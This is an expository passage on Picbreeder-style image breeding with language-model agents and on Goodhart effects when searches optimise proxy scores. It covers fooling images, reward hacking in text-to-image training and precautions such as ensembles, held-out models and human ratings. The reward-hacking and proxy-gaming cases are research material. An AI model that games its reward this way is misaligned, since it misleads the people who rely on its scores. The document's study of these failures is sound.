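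A small neural network draws each picture by computing the colour of each point from its horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. Its neurons compute simple functions such as sine waves, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetrical. For example, a pattern built only from the vertical position and a bell curve of the horizontal position is the same on the left and the right. The breeding algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so later pictures can build on the structure of earlier ones.

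Picbreeder set no goal, and this seems to have mattered. Users reached one of its best-known images, a skull, in 74 generations, through pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used the skull and five other Picbreeder images as targets. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm but had a program select the parents that most resembled the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation instead of 15, and up to 30,000 generations. None of the 20 runs aimed at the skull reached it. One of the 20 aimed at a picture of an eye succeeded, after 4,840 generations, while a Picbreeder user had needed 12. The eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a program selecting for resemblance would have discarded them.

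The comparison favours Picbreeder's users in one way, because none of them was trying to breed that particular skull. If they had all started again, they would probably have found other things. Woolley and Stanley agree that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again. Their experiment therefore shows that resemblance to a target can be a poor guide, but not that people are better at reaching targets. A fair test of models would also have to let them search without a target.

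### The replication

Earle and colleagues had records of 9,758 published images and their ancestry, up to Picbreeder's closure around 2016. They tried to recreate the conditions under which people had bred these images, not the images themselves.

Each session starts with 100 pictures from a shared archive, with 20 each from the top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and a random selection. The model continues from one of these or starts with new random networks. In each generation, it chooses parents from 15 pictures and can change the mutation strength or switch between colour and greyscale. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title. Separate copies of the model rate pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings help determine which pictures later sessions start with.

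Gemini 2.5 Pro was the default model. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, which produced an archive of 2,000 pictures, and Earle and colleagues repeated it with six random seeds. They varied three things:

- Noise is the probability that a random action replaces the model's choice during a session. By default it is zero.
- Memory is the number of earlier steps in the session that the model can see. By default it is one.
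- Personalities are short traits, such as "You prefer images that look like swirling whirlpools." A language model wrote 1,000 of them, and each session used one at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000. The default model had none.

### Four measures of an archive

Earle and colleagues compared the archives using four numbers:

- Semantic recall measures how well an archive depicts common objects. For each of 1,824 object names, a program finds the picture whose embedding best matches the name, then combines the results. The paper's definition refers to distances, but its results treat higher values as better, so the numbers appear to be similarities.
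- Visual coverage measures how varied the pictures look. A program picks 100 pictures one at a time, each as far as possible from those already picked in an AligNet embedding space. The score is the smallest radius at which spheres around these 100 pictures contain all the others.
- Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to text. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for every picture, and another model turns the captions into embeddings.
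- Tree balance is calculated from the family tree. It is high when the branches are about equal in size, and low when the models keep breeding from a few favourites.

The two coverage scores depend on few pictures. If an archive has a visual coverage of 0.6, it must contain 101 pictures that are all at least 0.6 apart from one another. The other 1,899 could be copies of those 101 without lowering the score.

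| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of actions random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
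| Memory of whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

People beat random choice by 0.069 on visual coverage, but the default model barely beat it. Random choice has the highest tree balance and people fall in the middle, so tree balance isn't a scale of quality.

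Replacing a quarter of the model's choices with random actions raised both coverage scores without lowering semantic recall. With three quarters of the actions random, the pictures were still varied, but semantic recall dropped to 0.084.

More memory didn't reliably help. With no memory, the model often published duplicates. With ten steps of memory, it did even worse on semantic recall and visual coverage. The scores recovered when the model could see the whole session, but only that setting's prompt told it to avoid redundant or boring pictures and to explain how its choice was new. Those extra instructions may have caused the recovery.

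A pool of ten personalities didn't increase visual coverage, apparently because each one kept returning to its own part of the archive. One that looked for the red of terracotta clay produced many nearly identical red swatches. With 1,000 personalities and 2,000 sessions, each personality gets only about two sessions, so it is unlikely to find its own earlier work among the 100 pictures it can choose from. It usually has to start from a picture that suited a different personality, which Earle and colleagues suggest could produce bolder changes.

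### A human score without human pictures

The archives from 1,000 personalities scored 0.734 on semantic coverage, against 0.730 for the human archive. The difference is well within the standard error of 0.013, so the result is best treated as a tie, which by this measure alone would mean the models had replaced the people.

The images are evidence against that conclusion. Earle and colleagues report that 10 to 20% of the images in the many-agent archives (200 to 400 in an archive of 2,000) were dense, usually grey patterns that they couldn't interpret. Such patterns were almost absent from the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, inputs that make a model give answers a person would find baseless.

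Semantic coverage could reward these patterns because Gemini has to write a caption for every picture, even one that shows nothing. If it describes one pattern as woven cloth, another as a circuit board and a third as rippling water, the captions are far apart in meaning and the archive appears to contain three different subjects. Since 101 widely separated captions are enough to determine the score, 200 such patterns could in principle produce a high score by themselves. Gemini also chose the pictures, so anything it wrongly recognised while breeding a pattern could reappear in the caption.

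Here the proxy reached the human level but its target didn't. The target was a wide range of meaningful images, and the proxy was semantic coverage, the spread of the images' captions. No model was optimizing for semantic coverage during these runs, but a researcher who picked the setting with the highest coverage would have chosen the archives with the most unreadable pictures.

It isn't certain that the patterns caused the high score. Recalculating it without them would show how much they contributed. Earle and colleagues suggest another test, captioning the same pattern several times to see whether the descriptions vary. They suspect that sessions with different personalities altered the same patterns until the patterns suited several traits at once. Some traits, such as "You are drawn to the aesthetic of bad analog TV reception," also encouraged noise. A person given that instruction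 might choose static too, so a strange picture isn't always a failure of judgement.

### Favourites and duplicates

Without noise or personalities, the archives contained dozens of small variations on the same picture, often a fox or a fishbone. Several runs with a memory of ten steps produced many soda-can tops. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle et al., 2026), an interactive article, shows the highest-rated pictures from one of these runs. Each is a can lid seen from above, with a perfect rating of 5.00.

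Later sessions are more likely to see and breed from highly rated pictures, so a favourite can keep spreading. The original site also promoted popular images, but its ratings came from people with different tastes. Adding noise to choices within sessions barely changed the models' tendency to branch from the same few pictures.

Earle and colleagues also compare the ancestry of two pictures of cars. In the human archive, the car's ancestors included a face, an eye and a frog. The models' car came from pictures with titles such as "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament". Earle and colleagues conclude that people made larger leaps between ideas than the models did. This fits the other evidence of fixation, although two hand-picked lineages can't show how common such leaps were.

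Semantic fidelity, an alternative measure, would have rewarded the fixation. It finds the best-matching object name for each picture and averages the similarity scores over all the pictures. Suppose an archive has a clear skull with a similarity of 0.12 and a vague bird with 0.06, so its fidelity is 0.09. Replacing the bird with a second skull raises the fidelity to 0.12, even though the archive now depicts only one thing. Earle and colleagues warn that anyone could game this measure by endlessly reproducing one recognisable image. In their memory tests, the sessions with no memory scored best on fidelity, and adding personalities lowered it.

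Semantic recall is harder to raise this way because only the best picture for each object name counts. Duplicates don't lower it, though, so an archive could fill up with can lids and keep its semantic recall, as long as it still had one good picture of each of the other objects.

### Newer and smaller models

A preview version of the newer Gemini 3 Pro had lower semantic recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Earle and colleagues also judged its pictures to be worse. It often got stuck on mushroom shapes. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards busy abstract patterns, and two models from the Qwen3-VL family produced almost nothing but such patterns.

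The preview of Gemini 3 Pro was the newest model in the comparison, so the results don't cover later models, but they show that a newer model isn't automatically a better breeder. This may be because developers train models to finish tasks with a clear right answer, while Picbreeder rewards a willingness to abandon a plan when something unexpected turns up. Earle and colleagues suggest a similar reason why models may be less likely than people to choose on a whim.

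### How fair was the comparison?

*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Sakana AI's short summary of the research, says that the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But the prompt gave them the goal "to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", which the original site did not set. Semantic recall rewards this resemblance, so the default model may have beaten random choice partly because it followed instructions. The goal may also have discouraged the models from keeping abstract shapes that could have led to interesting images later.

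But many Picbreeder users also liked recognisable things. Secretan and colleagues report that the ten most common tags included "Face", "Eye", "Fish" and "Bird", though "Cool Pattern" was among them too. Rerunning the experiment without the goal would show how much the goal affected the results.

The models also had less freedom over when to stop. People could stop when they found something good. Half of their published images came from sessions of 11 generations or fewer, and the longest session lasted 765. A model had to publish whatever it had after 20 generations. Earle and colleagues imposed this rule because models that could choose when to publish kept publishing minor variations in quick succession.

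A pool of random personalities may also be a poor substitute for Picbreeder's users. By 2010, the site had more than 500 registered users, but the ten who published the most had produced over half of the top-rated images. One person had published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total. These users could learn from one session to the next and return to an idea months later, while each model session started with no memory of earlier ones. If the archive's quality came mainly from a few experienced people, helping the models remember earlier sessions might improve results more than adding personalities. Earle and colleagues suggest doing this by training models on records of past sessions.

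Finally, no new human raters compared the archives. Earle and colleagues already thought the human pictures were more evocative and diverse, and they chose measures to capture that impression, so the human archive's lead on some of these measures is not independent evidence that it is better. The measures of image content also depend on embeddings and captions, which have the same weaknesses as the scores these measures are meant to check. Earle and colleagues say that user studies could help calibrate the measures.

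### Inside the networks

Open-ended breeding may have a benefit that doesn't appear in the pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network with the same layout as the one that produced the Picbreeder skull and gave it random weights. They then trained it to reproduce the skull's pixels using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The copy looked identical to the original skull.

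They then drew the output of every neuron as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the layers were a disorderly patchwork until the final image, where symmetry first appeared.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and features that should be independent affect one another (entangled). A unified factored representation stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

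Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while similar changes in the copy distorted the whole face. They tried to choose typical examples that showed both networks favorably, and they published the full set. They warn that the problem may not affect every use of gradient descent.

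Any score based only on the finished picture would be the same for both skulls, just as it would be for the Game of Life and a recording of it. Visual coverage, semantic coverage and semantic recall are scores of this kind, so they can't show whether a search has found networks that are easy to build on.

Earle and colleagues tried the same changes on a skull that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had bred. The result fell between those for the other two skulls. The shape changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no single weight controlled a feature as clear as the mouth. This is encouraging, but the same model filled most of its archives with abstract patterns, so the orderly structure may owe more to NEAT's gradual growth of the network than to the model's selections. Earle and colleagues mention NEAT as a possible explanation, along with differences between the skulls themselves.

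NEAT alone doesn't guarantee a tidy network, though. When Woolley and Stanley used it to evolve networks toward target pictures, it often reproduced the two simplest ones, but the resulting networks were two to four times as large as the originals. Wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, reset most of its weights and trained it with gradient descent, and some of the symmetrical features came back.

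Do and colleagues also used a model's judgement to measure this kind of structure. They changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. A weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass, so a network with many idle weights could score well without being well organised. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, but report that it agreed with their own observations when comparing networks.

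The internal structure can affect how much a network forgets when it is trained further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks to open and close the skull's mouth, using only the pixels in that part of the image. After 30 cycles, the Picbreeder network still drew the rest of the face well, while the conventionally trained network's had deteriorated. Most of the new targets were made by changing weights in the Picbreeder networks, which could have favoured those networks. But the Picbreeder networks also forgot less on two targets made with a separate image editor. They lost their advantage when the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, which didn't fit the structure they had learned.

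This benefit may not require people. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress the first's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. When the first network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its neurons formed more regular patterns than those of a conventionally trained copy. But the method needs a finished picture to reproduce, and the butterfly existed only because Picbreeder users had come across it and kept it.

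## What happens when a search optimises the score, and which precautions help?

Unreadable patterns spread through some of the Picbreeder archives even though no model was optimising semantic coverage. ASAL's searches put far more pressure on the score, because they keep moving towards the parameters that score best. Some high-scoring worlds are what the researcher wanted and others have scores that are too high, and the search moves towards both.

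### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score always favours worlds that are overrated by chance. If two Lenia worlds are equally interesting but CLIP happens to spread the frames of one further apart, the search selects that world. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

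Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only an approximation that worked well enough in the range where someone had checked it. For example, people and image models agree fairly well about photographs, but a search for novelty in Lenia starts with images very unlike photographs. In other cases, the relationship changes at some point. While a Lenia pattern survives, larger changes between frames may well mean there is more to watch, but the largest change can come when the pattern dies and the screen goes blank. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

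Causal Goodhart happens when a search changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a score may come to favour length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Colour could cause the same problem in artificial life if, with a fixed renderer, livelier worlds tend to be more colourful. In ASAL's neural cellular automata, the search can adjust the renderer too, so it can add colour without changing the behaviour.

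Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. A cellular automaton has no goals, but the people who use it do. If a novelty score became a standard benchmark, research groups would have a reason to choose renderers and sampling intervals that raise it, much as schools concentrated on pupils near the C grade. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Worlds of learning agents could come closer to the adversarial case if an agent's survival depended on the score.

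### How much of the winner's lead is error?

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let $V$ be how interesting a world really is, $X$ the error, and $U=V+X$ the score. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected interest of a world with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the two variances. When they are equal, the fraction is one half. On average, half of the winner's lead over an ordinary world is real and half is error.

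For the 262,144 life-like rules, suppose interest and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the highest should lie about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, at 6.5. The true interest of the top-scoring rule would average only 3.2. The most interesting rule would have about 4.6, so the search probably misses that rule, but it finds one more interesting than about 999 in every 1,000. If the error had three times the variance of interest, the top-scoring rule's interest would average 2.3.

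Under these assumptions, searching harder always helps, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains. Normal distributions thin out so quickly that fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from fairly high values of both $V$ and $X$.

Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of interest and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

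$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, as the threshold rises, the worlds that pass it are no more interesting than worlds picked at random. If interest and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, error still makes up half of the winner's lead on average. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that the winner's score is then usually almost all interest or almost all error, with even odds.

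A rare fault in the score is enough to produce a similar effect. In the equal-variance example, suppose one world in 10,000 gets an extra 10 points by mistake, whether or not it is interesting. The table shows the average true interest of the chosen world.

| Method of choosing | No faults | One fault in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 worlds | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Best of 262,144 worlds | 3.2 | 1.4 |
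| Random choice from the top 1% of 262,144 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The larger search gives better results unless some worlds have the fault, in which case it gives worse ones. About 26 of the 262,144 worlds are faulty, and they take nearly all of the top 26 places. An ordinary validation study would probably miss the problem, because the correlation between score and interest is 0.71 with or without the faulty worlds, and a random sample of 200 worlds has a 2% chance of including one.

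ASAL's novelty score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it equals one minus an average cosine and so can't exceed 2. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score can behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range it covers. The Lenia worlds of Baid and colleagues had average novelty scores of about 0.04 to 0.06, which leaves plenty of room below the limit for rare, large errors.

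El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further doesn't help the true goal, and strong when doing so harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which case occurs.

The assumption that interest and error are independent is doubtful. A reader commenting on the essay argued that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in different domains, which is unlike random noise. For instance, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of mannequins. The essay notes that without independence, the winner can be worse than a random choice even if the score is unbiased. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

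Researchers can at least check the shape of the score distribution's tail. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two models of human preference gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. Kumar has published ASAL's scores for all the life-like rules, so anyone could run the same check on them. If a handful of rules scored far above the rest, they would be either the best in the substrate or the ones the score overrates most, and someone would have to look at them to find out which.

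### Confident labels on meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) hoped to breed recognisable pictures without human help. Small networks of the kind used in Picbreeder drew the pictures, and the image classifier AlexNet replaced the users who would normally select them. AlexNet had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs. For each category, the program stored the picture that AlexNet labelled with the most confidence. It then repeatedly altered a copy of a stored picture, and the copy replaced the stored picture in any category where it scored higher.

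After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88%, similar to that for real photographs. Many pictures scored at least 99.99%, yet a person who didn't know the category could not have named the object. The picture for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water. To score highly, a picture needed only the features that distinguish its category from the other 999. Many pictures repeated one element, and deleting the extra copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly.

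Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides the space of all possible images into classes, including vast regions that contain no photographs. A picture can lie deep inside the region for "starfish" and still be far from every photograph of one. They propose that a model which also estimated how probable an image is could discount such pictures. In artificial life, this would also discount truly new creatures, because their images are improbable too.

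The same team used almost the same components for a method they called Innovation Engines. Much as in ASAL, a network that recognises objects was meant to lead a search towards new kinds of picture instead of endless static. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, reports that the method produced many images resembling creative depictions of real objects. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* mentions a recognisable skull and butterfly. A university art show accepted some of the work and gave it an award.

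Both searches maximised a classifier's confidence, but one project is famous for nonsense and the other for art, mainly because people judged the pictures by different standards. A picture counts as a fooling image if a viewer can't name its subject without help. In a gallery, a picture needs only to be a striking version of its title, and the artist can choose the best from a large collection. Nguyen and colleagues say that some pictures in the fooling study, including a bagel, a strawberry and a computer keyboard, also resembled their categories once a viewer knew the label. They had entered similar examples in the competition.

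How the program drew the pictures also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues let evolution set every pixel separately, it produced static. Even after 20,000 generations, only 45 of the 1,000 categories reached 99% confidence, and nobody would have recognised those pictures unprompted. The small networks could draw both art and nonsense, and AlexNet classified both with very high confidence.

Lehman and colleagues later evolved solid objects. Their program drew each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences, so an object had to look right to the classifier from every angle. Twenty-three people ranked sets of three images by resemblance to a category. One image had a confidence above 95% for that category, one had about 20%, and one belonged to another category. People ranked the first two significantly above the third. This shows that the score carried some information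 about what people see, but ranking three images is much easier than recognising an object unprompted.

Letting the search evolve the background colour also significantly increased the classifier's confidence. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a network whose training images nearly always show fish in water may recognise a fish only against a blue background. This is a case of causal Goodhart, because changing the background raises the score without making the object more like a fish.

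CLIP can also give a single image high scores for many different captions, even when people can't recognise the image or don't see any connection with the captions, as Freiberger, Kun and colleagues showed in *CLIPMasterPrints* (2023). So when a Lenia world scores well for "a caterpillar", the researcher should also check its score for unrelated prompts. If the frame scores equally well for "a teapot" and "a motorway", the caterpillar score is weak evidence that it looks like a caterpillar. The optional term that Baid and colleagues describe gives some protection, but only against images that also match other prompts on the researcher's list.

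### Training against a model of human taste

Developers of image generators optimise scores of this kind on purpose. They collect people's choices between pairs of images, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then adjust the generator so that its images score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer image $a$ to image $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

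$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

A lead of 2 points predicts that $a$ will win 88% of the time. The training data consist of existing images made by generators or artists, so they provide little evidence about the unusual images a generator might make after long training against the reward.

Researchers studied the problem first in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared the optimised reward with a "gold" score that stood in for true quality. Kwa and colleagues cite it as evidence that true performance starts to fall if training moves the model too far from its starting point. Developers therefore often add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed.

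Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising a generator for departing from its normal behaviour can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a generator behaves normally except that one image in 10,000 triggers a scoring fault and receives 100,000 points. The average reward rises by 10, but the penalty is tiny because the generator's outputs have hardly changed.

Recent studies report the same problem in image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the available rewards as inherently partial because each captures only one aspect of quality, such as beauty or agreement with the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) finds that standard reward models give too much weight to bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In one example, after 500 training steps against the reward model HPSv3,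 a generator produced an image that scored high but ignored parts of the prompt. Scoring each requirement separately exposed the failure, because the image did well on visual polish but badly on prompt details and structure.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as the reward going up while people judge the images to be worse. It is hard to predict when this will start. In the HPSv3 example it had started by step 500, but it may have begun much earlier, and the timing could differ with another reward or prompt. It can't be detected from the reward alone, because the reward rises both before and after hacking starts.

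With little extra work, researchers could find the point in an artificial-life search where raising the score stops improving the worlds. They would save the best-scoring world at regular intervals, perhaps every 500 rounds of a 10,000-round search, and have people rate the 20 saved worlds in random order. If the ratings peaked at round 3,000 while the score kept climbing, the last 7,000 rounds would have made the worlds worse in the raters' judgement. A single run would be noisy, and the result might not apply to another substrate.

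### A second model outside the search

A researcher can search with one model and evaluate the winner with another. If the two models' errors are independent, the errors that raised the winner's first score won't systematically raise its second. In the example with 262,144 rules, the winner scored 6.5 but had a true interest of 3.2. A second score with independent errors would average 3.2, so it would give an unbiased estimate of the winner's true interest, though it wouldn't find a better rule.

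Two models often share errors. Suppose half of the error variance is common to both. The second score then averages 4.9, which overstates the winner's interest by 50%. The researcher could tell from the gap between the two scores that the first was inflated, but not that the second was too.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often such errors carry over to another classifier. They evolved pictures for one classifier and tested them on a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The second classifier chose the same label for 64% of the pictures, and both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6%. When the two classifiers had different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the labels matched for 17% to 21% of the pictures. A second model would therefore have exposed most of the fooling images, especially if it had a different design, but a substantial minority would have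 passed.

DINOv2 is a reasonable check on a search that uses CLIP, because the two models differ in design and training. But both learned mostly from pictures of our world, and both would probably place a blank frame far from a patterned one. DINOv2 might then make the same error as CLIP when scoring a Lenia pattern that dies. The check also loses its value if the researcher keeps rerunning the search until the result scores well with DINOv2, because DINOv2 has then become part of what the search optimises.

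Showing the same model a new view takes less work. Lehman and colleagues printed five of their evolved objects and gave photographs of them to the classifier that had guided the search. The classifier still labelled the starfish correctly, but "mushroom" fell to sixth place, behind a specific type of mushroom, and "hammerhead shark" fell to eighth, behind "hammer". For a simulation, the researcher could change the colours, move the pattern or start from a new random state. This catches errors that depend on one picture, but not a bias that affects every view.

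### Ensembles

Averaging several models' scores during the search should cancel some of their errors. In the equal-variance example, half of the winner's lead is real with one model. That share rises to 75% with three models whose errors are independent. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, the share is 60% with three models and can't exceed 67% however many are added.

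Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent evolved pictures from fooling the score by using an ensemble of three classifiers. After 4,000 generations, evolution had still found pictures with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. An average that high requires at least 70% confidence from each classifier, so these pictures fooled all three. The median average confidence across all categories was 65%.

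Multiplying the scores, as Lehman and colleagues did with their six views, is stricter than averaging them. If five views have a confidence of 0.9 and the sixth has 0.1, the average is 0.77 but the product is only 0.06. A single low score from one model or view can therefore rule out a world. The drawback is that a good world can also be ruled out because one model fails to recognise it, which is most likely with unfamiliar forms of life.

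### Teaching the model its mistakes

Another precaution is to retrain the model on the pictures that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra category for fooling images, retrained the classifier and ran evolution again. This did not help a classifier of handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found unreadable pictures that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

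The results looked much better for photographs, where median confidence fell from 88% to 12% after one round of retraining. But when Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained classifier 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the new category. It had learned to detect the drawing method as well as the nonsense. A model retrained on misleading frames from Lenia could likewise learn to reject Lenia frames in general.

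### Baselines and early stopping

It is easy to test a measure on blank screens, frozen grids and static, and any measure that ranks them highly is unsuitable for a search. Static is included because of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching random noise. The test covers only the failures that someone thought to include, and a search can find others.

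A random baseline is more informative, but only if the comparison uses a measure that the search did not optimise, such as a second model's scores or human ratings. Even if the optimised score were pure noise, the best of 1,000 worlds would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average world, so beating a typical random world on that score doesn't show that the winner is better. The random-selection archive of Earle and colleagues was useful because it allowed a comparison on visual coverage, which the models weren't optimising. They barely beat random selection on it.

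A researcher could also run the same search with an embedding model whose weights are random. If viewers liked the results just as much, their appeal would come from the substrate and the optimiser, not from CLIP's training.

Stopping early limits the damage from errors that only a long search would find. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* treats early stopping as a partial remedy, since it halts training before the images collapse but doesn't remove the causes. For a finite list such as the life-like rules, the equivalent is to pick at random from the top 1% instead of taking the winner, which AI safety researchers call quantilisation. In the table above, this keeps the average interest at 1.9 whether or not the score has rare faults, but taking the winner gives 3.2 when the score is sound. Quantilisation also fails if the faults are common, because if one world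 in 100 had the fault, nearly all of the top 1% would be mistakes.

### Restricted substrates

The restricted substrates that Kumar and colleagues recommend are a strong defence for life-like rules. ASAL scored every rule on a fixed list, so the search could not go beyond that list and could at worst rank the rules badly.

However, the fooling experiments show that restricting a search doesn't always make it safer. Evolution with free pixels could in principle draw anything, but the classifier's median confidence in its images was only 22%. With the small networks, which could draw only regular patterns, the median reached 88% in a quarter as many generations. These patterns were easier to search through and contained the edges, textures and repetitions that the classifier responded to. Lenia and neural cellular automata also produce smooth, repetitive textures easily, so they may be more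 like the small networks than free pixels.

The best restrictions stop the search from adjusting anything it could use to inflate the score, such as the renderer or starting state. The search could still find a rule that fills the screen with a misleading texture.

### Repeated captions

Earle and colleagues suggested captioning the same picture several times, since widely varying captions would suggest that the model is guessing. The model would have to write each caption without its earlier ones in context, and with some randomness, because otherwise it could repeat itself. A program could convert the captions into embeddings and discount any picture whose captions have a low average similarity.

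This test would miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. AlexNet gives the same picture the same label every time, so a fooling image that it labels with 99.99% confidence would pass. Captions from a second model would catch some of these mistakes, but not those that both models make. The test could also penalise the most original worlds. A creature unlike anything on Earth has no agreed name, and three people might describe it as a jellyfish, a flower and a lung. Varied captions therefore justify having a person look at a picture, but not deleting it automatically.

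### People at the end of the search

Human ratings are the most direct check, and they are most valuable for the worlds with the highest scores. A study of randomly chosen worlds may find a good correlation between scores and ratings but miss the errors that a search finds. Raters also need to see lower-scoring worlds for comparison. Lehman and colleagues set a good example by showing high-scoring, moderate and mismatched images together to people who didn't know which was which.

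Many of the fooling images looked reasonable once a viewer knew the label, so asking "Does this look like a caterpillar?" encourages people to agree. It would be better to ask them what they see before revealing the prompt. For novelty searches, a viewer could watch two worlds side by side and choose which one to keep watching.

A small study can detect a large difference. If people preferred the high-scoring world to a random one in 20 of 30 independent pairs, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Distinguishing the top 1% from the top 5% would take far more ratings, and viewers get tired. If researchers use the ratings to retrain the score and then search again, they need new ratings for the new winners, because the next search will favour worlds that the retrained score still overrates.
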